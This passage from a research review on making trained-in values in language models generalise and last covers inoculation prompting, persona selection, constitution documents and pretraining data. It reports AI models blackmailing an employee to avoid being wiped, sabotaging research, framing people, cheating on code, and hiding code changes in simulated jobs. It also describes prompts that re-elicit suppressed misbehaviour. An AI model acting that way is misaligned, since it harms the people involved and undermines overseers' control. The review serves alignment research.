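The hypothesis is therefore more plausible if "makes sense" refers only to content. For the story about the accounts, this means that the circumstances shouldn't explain the assistant's honesty too well. If the user has just asked for a list of mistakes, reporting one is ordinary obedience, and a model may learn only to report mistakes on request. If nobody asked and a reward is at stake, honesty is the better explanation. (Reasons that the assistant gives for its own choice are a different kind of explanation, because they connect the act to its values and not to an outside request.)

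This argument is about how widely an effect spreads, and a narrow effect can still last a long time. Neither team trained inoculated models on other data to see whether the effects lasted. However, Wichers and colleagues found signs in early experiments that inoculation protects less well as training on the same data continues. They suggest that the training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

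### The behaviour stays available

An inoculated model can still produce the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction at test time, and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction restored.

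Some of that 48.1% may be obedience, since the model was instructed to be malicious. Misaligned answers to innocent prompts are better evidence that the training had a lasting effect. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" brought back misaligned answers in a model trained on inoculated insecure code. The models trained on code for teaching also gave a small share of misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class, while the original model gave none.

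Instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated a model against the Hitler persona, then brought the persona back with prompts that included "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a version of the method that uses an invented word as the cue. Prompts denying that the cue applied often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

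To find what these prompts have in common, Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared it with the average activity on the inoculated training examples. Prompts that produced more similar activity also brought back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter ones. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. The gap was much larger in models inoculated against writing in capitals, where the correlations were about 0.9 for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity.

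These are correlations in one family of models, so they don't prove that the internal state causes the behaviour to return. But they help explain why "You write secure code" can be a trigger. Although it describes the opposite of what the model learned to do, it may put the model in a state close to the one in which it learned to write flawed programs.

### When learning in one context reaches others

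A training prompt might limit the spread of a behaviour without explaining it, because the model may learn to show the behaviour only when the prompt is present. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated and extended seven experiments from the inoculation literature and found that even fixed prompts unrelated to the traits could stop a trait from appearing when the prompt was absent. Standard inoculation prompts had the same effect, which sometimes weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next reduced the problem.

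*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that drawing the instruction from a smaller set of wordings gives better protection, as one would expect if part of the protection comes from a recognizable cue. The irrelevant prompts that failed for Tan and Wichers therefore don't show that the protection comes entirely from a prompt's meaning. The meaning and the cue probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

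In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues try to predict which training contexts will keep a behaviour from spreading to others. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it enacts without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default should change the part of the model shared across prompts, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a prompt that brings out a very different persona should mostly change that persona.

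To test this, they trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users or cheating on code. They used 15 different system prompts, which made 120 trained models. For each one, they calculated how narrowly the behaviour had spread:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

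Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. This might explain why Tan and colleagues' neutral coding prompt failed as an inoculation, since a prompt about a helpful assistant that writes code is probably close to the default.

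Zhao and colleagues then deliberately moved a prompt closer to the default. They trained Qwen to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt just as it would with no special prompt. When they later taught it to cheat under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so it cheated about as often under the other prompts. The trained behavior spread more broadly in all nine tests of this kind. Some of the broadening may come from extra training of any kind, however. In one control, an alignment exercise with two unrelated personas barely moved the mentor prompt, yet narrowness for agreeing with users still fell from 26.0 to 16.9.

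The model also suggests a way to limit spread without describing the bad behaviour in advance. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the language model responds under its default prompt. When they taught Llama to mention goblins under a "helpful assistant" prompt without the penalty, it did so in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 64% and 6%.

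They also compared the penalty with inoculation in reinforcement learning, using programming tasks that let Qwen cheat. After ordinary training, Qwen cheated on 42% of problems under its default prompt. Inoculation reduced this to 23%, with large differences between runs, and the penalty reduced it to zero. Inoculation also left the model slightly less accurate than before training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. That result isn't directly comparable to the reduction in cheating, because a model can keep cheating at programming without becoming harmful elsewhere.

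The kind of instruction may matter too. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning needed quite specific ones. An experiment could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the context by using pairs of prompts that move a model equally far from its default persona, with only one prompt in each pair asking for the behaviour. If both prompts limited the behaviour's spread equally, the explanation would have added nothing.

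## Teaching values through hard cases and reasons

A model generalizes less from an answer when the user's request explains it, but may generalize more when the assistant gives reasons for its own choice. The main evidence is from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training Claude to behave well when a harmful act would help it reach its goal. Training on answers that discussed the ethics of the situation worked much better than training on answers that only avoided the harm.

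### Tests with a harmful shortcut

The tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that gave models simulated company jobs. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. While handling email, it learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of Kutasov and colleagues' work.

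Kutasov and colleagues mostly report the average result of three tests, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time.

They blame gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar job with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits persona selection, since a different name could bring out a different character.

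### Refusals, reasons and advice

Training on scenarios very similar to the tests only reduced the rate of harmful choices from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, then trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option.

Next, they changed the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt during generation and removing it before training. The best instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, and argues openly against rules it finds unjust but leaves the final decision to humans. The assistant again declined to do harm, but it put more effort into addressing its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

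| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also weighs its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

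The comparison between 15% and 3% doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. A published example of a plain refusal also gives a one-sentence reason, that sabotage would compromise the assistant's integrity. The added instruction also called for particular values, such as deferring to humans, so the two datasets may have differed in which values they expressed and how fully they explained them.

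The last row of the table has the most surprising result. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once accidentally cut off power to 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to pick a number because it thinks the people responsible for the grid should decide. It suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps by itself and requiring approval for anything that could cause a serious outage.

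Nothing in this conversation resembles blackmail or a threat to replace the assistant. Even so, 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training on scenarios like the tests. Its training included such scenarios and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

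### How Anthropic made the advice data

Claude did nearly all the work of producing the advice. The first step was to divide Claude's constitution into sections and generate, for each one, situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem with moderately high stakes. Claude drafted the user's message and then revised it, for instance to remove background that a real user wouldn't give. It was then told to follow the constitution and wrote a response. Finally, a new copy of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

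To find out which steps mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left some out. Without the revision of the user's message, the rate of harmful choices rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewriting of the response, it rose to 19%.

The 19% result is barely better than the 22% of a model with no extra training, so hard dilemmas had little effect unless the responses were very good. The model that wrote the unrewritten responses had also been told to follow the constitution, so the rewriting must have added something that this instruction alone did not. Kutasov and colleagues didn't establish what that was, but it could be better reasons, closer agreement with the constitution or a more consistent character.

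Rewritten responses can teach a model quite specific values. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on responses revised to fit a consequentialist, duty-based or virtue-based outlook showed the matching outlook in a detailed test, while revisions that favoured subordination had a weaker effect. Training that taught only a general lesson to "be good" would not have produced these differences.

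### Documents and stories about the character

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Claude its constitution. The most effective documents either imitated web pages, papers and podcast transcripts or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might write about a country's constitution. Some were neutral or critical. The team mixed in fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them designed around blackmail. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. It was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens. (These figures are for blackmail alone, so they aren't comparable with the averages in the table.)

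Stories can give a character's reasons for acting, including thoughts it would never say aloud. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. Although many were about ordinary awkward conversations, adding the stories cut harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more radical approach, which puts reflections on values into the training data from the start of pretraining.

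The documents taught the contents of the constitution better than conversations with the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions about values.

Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models answered differently when the researchers asked "what do you think" than when they asked what Claude thinks. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model had not fully adopted the character it had learned about. This difference remained after further training on high-quality conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 still shows it.

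### Whether the gains survive reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also prepared four versions of a smaller model and put each through reinforcement learning. The first had trained only on generic conversations and tasks. The second had also trained on the constitution documents. The third and fourth had trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations, which were about avoiding harm for the third and about the model's own values for the fourth.

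The versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in actively behaving admirably. The researchers describe the documents and the reinforcement learning as strengthening each other.

This is some of the most direct evidence that trained-in values can last, but the test was gentle. The reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. An example that agrees with later training can seem durable for the same reason. The experiment also didn't compare plain refusals with reasoned ones, so it can't show whether reasons make a value last longer. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

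They also acknowledge that they ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, that they can't fully explain why the methods work, and that other companies' models might respond differently. Their tests cover only a few kinds of harm. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but a 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog found agents altering records and hiding code changes in other simulated jobs. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models from several developers now refuse the published scenarios, and argues that a proper test requires harder, less public ones. In the original study, models misbehaved less when they said they were being tested, so some of the improvement since then could come from models recognizing the test.

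### Identical examples, different values

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The conversations don't show whether the assistant prefers cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American or for no deeper reason.

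The researchers wrote two specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to a general preference for affordable things, and the other to a general preference for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about the first specification and another copy on synthetic documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

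The first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect. Li and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasons behind examples before a model sees them can control which value it learns from them.

They then applied the method to a version of the agentic misalignment tests. Their specification drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They fine-tuned the models on simple conversations without tools. The table shows how often two models chose a harmful action. In the middle column, the conversations included written reasoning about the specification.

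| Model | Before this training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. The advantage shrank as the number of conversations grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero harmful choices even without the documents.

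Li and colleagues also tested the value of reasons more directly by comparing three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, a second also explained the values behind them, and a third was about as long as the second but gave more detailed rules instead. Models sometimes reinterpreted the rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations reduced this most, but detail also helped, so reasons may help partly by making rules clearer.

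### Attempts to reproduce the results

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. To show that documents change what a model learns from the conversations, the two together must add more than the sum of their separate effects:

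T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Here T is how strongly the model shows the value. Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 0.30 with neither documents nor conversations, 0.40 with documents only, 0.35 with conversations only and 0.60 with both. Then 0.60 − 0.35 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.15, so the combination adds 0.15 beyond the sum of the separate effects.

Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were not significant. Llama scored +0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo model scored +0.01 and +0.20 respectively. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. The reduction in agentic misalignment held up much better. Their own Qwen2.5 model made harmful choices 6% of the time after documents and conversations, close to the original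 5%.

A second set of experiments tested whether documents can teach rules that no fine-tuning example demonstrates. The researchers invented a seven-clause charter for assigning ships' crews to trading runs, trained models on documents about every clause, and then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. Some of what looks like learning from principles may therefore be learning from examples in the documents.

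In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found little benefit from giving reasons for rules. They trained separate copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived most of the rules from loyalty to America. The resulting models did about equally well on tests of honesty and misalignment. After later training that rewarded breaking the rules, they were also about equally likely to argue that a rule didn't apply.

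This result conflicts with Li and colleagues' comparison, but the two studies used very different kinds of reasons. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason is a poor guide to what counts as harm, whereas an explanation of how fear distorts judgment tells a model something about the situations it will face. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution. Their experiment is good evidence that adding just any reason isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that good reasons don't help.

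Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the model on conversations much like the advice data, then gave it four tests that looked quite different from those conversations, including one in which it acts as a therapist to a client with delusions. The conversations improved results on all four tests, and documents improved results on most of them. Critiquing and rewriting responses seemed to be the most important step, which agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' 19% result, although the team didn't test each step separately.

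They spent many weeks without getting good results from documents, and their early models could name the intended traits but didn't reliably show them. One dataset contained many examples of the assistant asking for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the model learned the pattern they shared and asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. A model card hosted by FriendliAI reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters broke its constraints under pressure 19.2% of the time, instead of 37.2%, after training on a mixture that included just 291 advice examples.

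The clearest negative result comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, and another copy on documents about AIs choosing bad ones. After reasoning training, the two models behaved much the same on most tests. The experiment differs from Anthropic's in at least two important ways: the documents described fictional AIs and didn't explain the model's own values, and the later training included no safety data.

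### Hard situations and surprising answers

These experiments are only indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because a hard situation isn't the same as a schema-violating example. The user's dilemma may be unusual, but the model learns mainly from the assistant's answer, and Claude wrote those answers to fit the character it was supposed to have. Nobody measured how surprising those answers were to the model before training.

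Surprise may still explain part of the results, because the datasets that worked best were probably also the more surprising ones. The model wrote the plain refusals without any special instruction, so they must already have been fairly likely responses. Adding an instruction and then removing it produced responses that the model would have been less likely to write by itself, and rewriting probably moved them further from its usual answers.

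Another instruction tested by Kutasov and colleagues supports this reading. They report that training on highly ethical responses reduced harmful choices more when each response was preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve the model's goals. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, because the instruction makes the ethical response less likely at first, so the model has to learn more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the training data gives an ethical response a probability of 0.9 and the model initially gives it 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, the pressure to change is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.59. If the ruthless instruction lowers the initial probability to 0.05, the pressure rises to ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05), or 2.89.

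Reasons, quality and variety are still plausible rival explanations. A refusal could come from a principled assistant or from one that thinks it would be caught, and stated reasons help to distinguish the two. If persona selection is right, reasons should therefore help even when they aren't surprising. Kutasov and colleagues provide separate evidence for variety. When they added unused tools and more varied system prompts to existing training tasks, without changing the users' requests, the model improved faster on the tests.

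Written reasons may not be necessary, though. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for good answers in difficult conversations, which involved conflicting interests or uncertain facts. These conversations made up 5% of the training data. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, so a wide range of subjects isn't essential either. But the researchers didn't train a model on easy conversations for comparison, so they can't say how much the difficulty contributed.

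An experimenter could separate these explanations with the advice data. Claude could write several good answers to each dilemma, some with reasons and some without, and the experimenter could pair an answer of each kind that are equally surprising to the model. Training one model on the answers with reasons and another on those without would show what reasons add. Comparing models trained on more and less surprising answers with equally good reasons would show what surprise adds.

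Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment includes the closest thing in this research to a schema-violating example. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favoured price over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Those 164 decisions contradicted the earlier training, but they were also the only ones that showed which motive to follow, so they may have changed the model's behaviour because they were informative, not because they were surprising.

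## How well trained-in values survive later training

Anthropic's value training survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour. A harder test is to teach a model a value, train it on something that doesn't support the value, such as chemistry or Python, and then test the value again. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, varying when the model learned the value, how much text taught it and which training method came afterwards. None of the studies discussed here tested whether how surprising the value examples are affects durability, so they bear on the hypothesis only indirectly.

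### The pull of the larger dataset

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason to expect values to fade. They argued that because pretraining uses far more text than value training, a model trained on something new tends to return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they called elasticity.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't fit all its training data perfectly. According to the theory, when a small new dataset disturbs the balance, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

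loss of fit to the value data ≈ k × loss of fit to the pretraining data

Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the value data. In an invented example, a model is trained on a trillion tokens of web text and a billion tokens about values, so k is 1,000. If later training raises the average loss on web text by 0.0005, it raises the average loss on the value examples by about 0.5. The model then gives a typical token of web text 0.05% less probability than before, and a typical token of a value example 39% less. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, because the same pull stretches a weak spring much further than a stiff one.

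If this is right, a value lasts if enough training text supports it. Schema-violating examples would have little lasting effect, because most of the expectations they contradict come from pretraining. But the theory treats the model as fitting all the datasets at once, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It also depends on an assumption about how text is distributed, which the researchers call its main limitation.

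In one suggestive experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. This may be because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer but ended up less safe than those trained on fewer. The initial drop in safety was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, as the theory would suggest. The new data directly opposed the old, so the result doesn't show that unrelated training would have the same effect.

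### Reading about AI during pretraining

If a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining, a developer can try to instill values at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. They filtered out most text about AI for one model. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behave well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

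The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Situations the added documents covered | Situations they didn't cover |
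|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Web text and badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

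The documents about badly behaved AIs had no such lasting effect when the researchers included them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model trained this way behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may target bad behaviour more easily when a model has been trained on a lot of it early on. Similar documents did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them later.

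This experiment comes fairly close to comparing examples that violate a model's expectations with examples that fit them. If web text mostly shows AIs misbehaving, documents about well-behaved AIs contradict what a model expects, while documents about badly behaved AIs confirm it. The contradicting documents changed the model's choices by 36 points and the confirming ones by 6, and only the contradicting ones improved behaviour in a way that lasted through post-training. But the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, so it was almost undecided and neither action should have surprised it much. Post-training also rewarded good behaviour, which favoured the documents about well-behaved AIs.

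Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity, the tendency of a model to drift back towards its behaviour before post-training when it is trained further. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. All the models stayed about where post-training had left them, including the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs, which had the most room to drift back.

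The conflict with Ji and colleagues' results may arise because their later training data opposed the trained behaviour, while the later data here was unrelated to it. Some of the Python and multiple-choice data also had the same format as the test, which could have helped the models keep answering well. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about how well the effect would last in a commercial model.

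### A persona from the first token

To test whether early training makes values last, an experimenter has to use the same text early and late. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes such an experiment, in which researchers gave a Qwen model a constitution and had it write a short first-person comment on each of about 10% of the documents in a pretraining set. By length, half of the annotated documents were harmful and half were harmless. Each comment considers the text so far in light of the constitution. It appears partway through the document, after a marker that later introduces the assistant's replies.

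The experiment used four versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens. An early version had the comments throughout pretraining, a late version had them only in the final stage, a third had them in both, and a baseline had none. The early and late versions learned from the same tokens, although the late one also processed the annotated documents a second time as context for the comments. All four versions then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in the persona's voice.

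Timing strongly affected the models' values. The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. The early version chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late version, which did no better than the baseline. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the late version and the baseline put learning and creativity first. In a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

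Late training was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. All the versions trained with comments resisted better than the baseline, and the late version did at least as well as the early one. The researchers suggest that recent exposure to the comments strengthened the refusals the model learned in post-training.

The early comments helped on the dilemmas only when post-training used the same persona. When post-training instead used the original answers to the same 300,000 prompts, the early version lost its advantage. The researchers call this link between the two stages persona binding. But the model had also learned something in pretraining that post-training didn't teach. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles,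 the early version still cited the article 21% as often as it did with the full set, while the baseline never cited it.

### Forgetting and replay

The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the versions became worse at following the constitution and handling the dilemmas, but those that had the comments from the start still did better than the others. Compliance with harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training gave no clear protection against this.

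The early version started ahead, so its staying ahead doesn't show that it forgot more slowly. Some of the loss may also have been in the models' ability to take the test. After the chemistry training, they could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to supply the beginning of each answer.

Mixing in 3,000 safety conversations from the original post-training, 5% as many as the chemistry examples, prevented most of the damage. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at about 2% for every version, and scores on values also recovered. This technique, called replay, is a standard way to limit forgetting. It worked for the baseline too, so a small number of replayed conversations could preserve the model's behaviour even when the persona hadn't been there from the start.

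A value that needs occasional replay to survive isn't durable in the sense used here, but a developer who controls the later training can easily include that replay. People who fine-tune a downloaded model may not include it, so early training would matter more in their case.

Another test suggests that the values and the refusals depend on different mechanisms inside the model. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's internal activity that drives refusals, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed, but the early version kept its lead on the dilemmas.

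### Why the best timing varies

Tice and colleagues found that late training worked almost as well as early training. When they added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs at the end of pretraining, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added about ten times as much throughout pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, however, late training had no effect on the dilemma results.

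The kind of text probably explains much of the difference. Tice and colleagues' documents show AIs making the sort of choice that the test measures. The model has to generalize further from short comments on web pages about other subjects, and it may need to see such comments in many contexts before they change its choices. No one has trained the same model on both kinds of text to check this.

The start of pretraining isn't always the best time to introduce safety data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added refusal examples and rewrites of harmful texts that explained the danger, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the model given safety data from the 20% point complied with the fewest harmful requests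 under ordinary sampling.

The result reversed when the researchers changed how the model generated text. They had also inserted a warning tag into harmful texts during pretraining, which let them discard possible answers that the model associated with the tag. With this method, introducing safety text from the beginning of pretraining worked best. Starting earlier also meant using more safety text, but the results didn't improve steadily with the amount. These tests measured compliance with harmful requests, which is narrower than having a value.

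Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and knowledge before safety training, which might teach only shallow rules if it comes too early. The surprise hypothesis would be a similar reason to wait, since a new model has no schemas to violate. But the persona that started at the first token did best on the dilemmas, and its comments presumably became more predictable as training went on. Examples of a value can therefore have a lasting effect even if they don't stay surprising.

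### When values move during post-training

Values can also change during post-training, and most of the change seems to come early. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions (such as whether to stop immigration) on 11 subjects. Another model classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. After a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its answers about immigration were neutral 38 percentage points more often. This shift was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca instead gave more supportive answers. These shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets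 to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a side effect.

Preference training on two standard datasets had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, although support for action on climate change rose by 20 to 27 points under two of three methods in one set of runs. They think the effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style and rarely in values.

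The researchers therefore wrote their own pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) with pro-immigration answers preferred raised support for immigration by 53 points in a Llama model that already leaned that way. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only partway, and opposition didn't become its usual position.

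Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing congruent and contrary values, and training appears to instill the congruent value more strongly. But equally strong learning of both could produce the same pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that support starts at 40% and opposition at 5%, and that training for either position multiplies its odds by ten. Support would reach 87% and opposition only 34%. The experiment also measured only how far the model moved, without further training on anything else to test which change lasted.

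Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found that a different kind of value changed early in training. They asked models what someone would say to a friend about a cake that deserved, for example, one star out of five, and used the answers to estimate how much weight a model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. They tracked these weights through eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods.

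The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model had a bigger lasting influence than the dataset or the method, and training two different models on the same data didn't make their weights converge. Murthy and colleagues attribute this to the base model and its pretraining. But both starting models had already been instruction-trained, so the experiment can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of instruction training.

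### Models trained on their own answers

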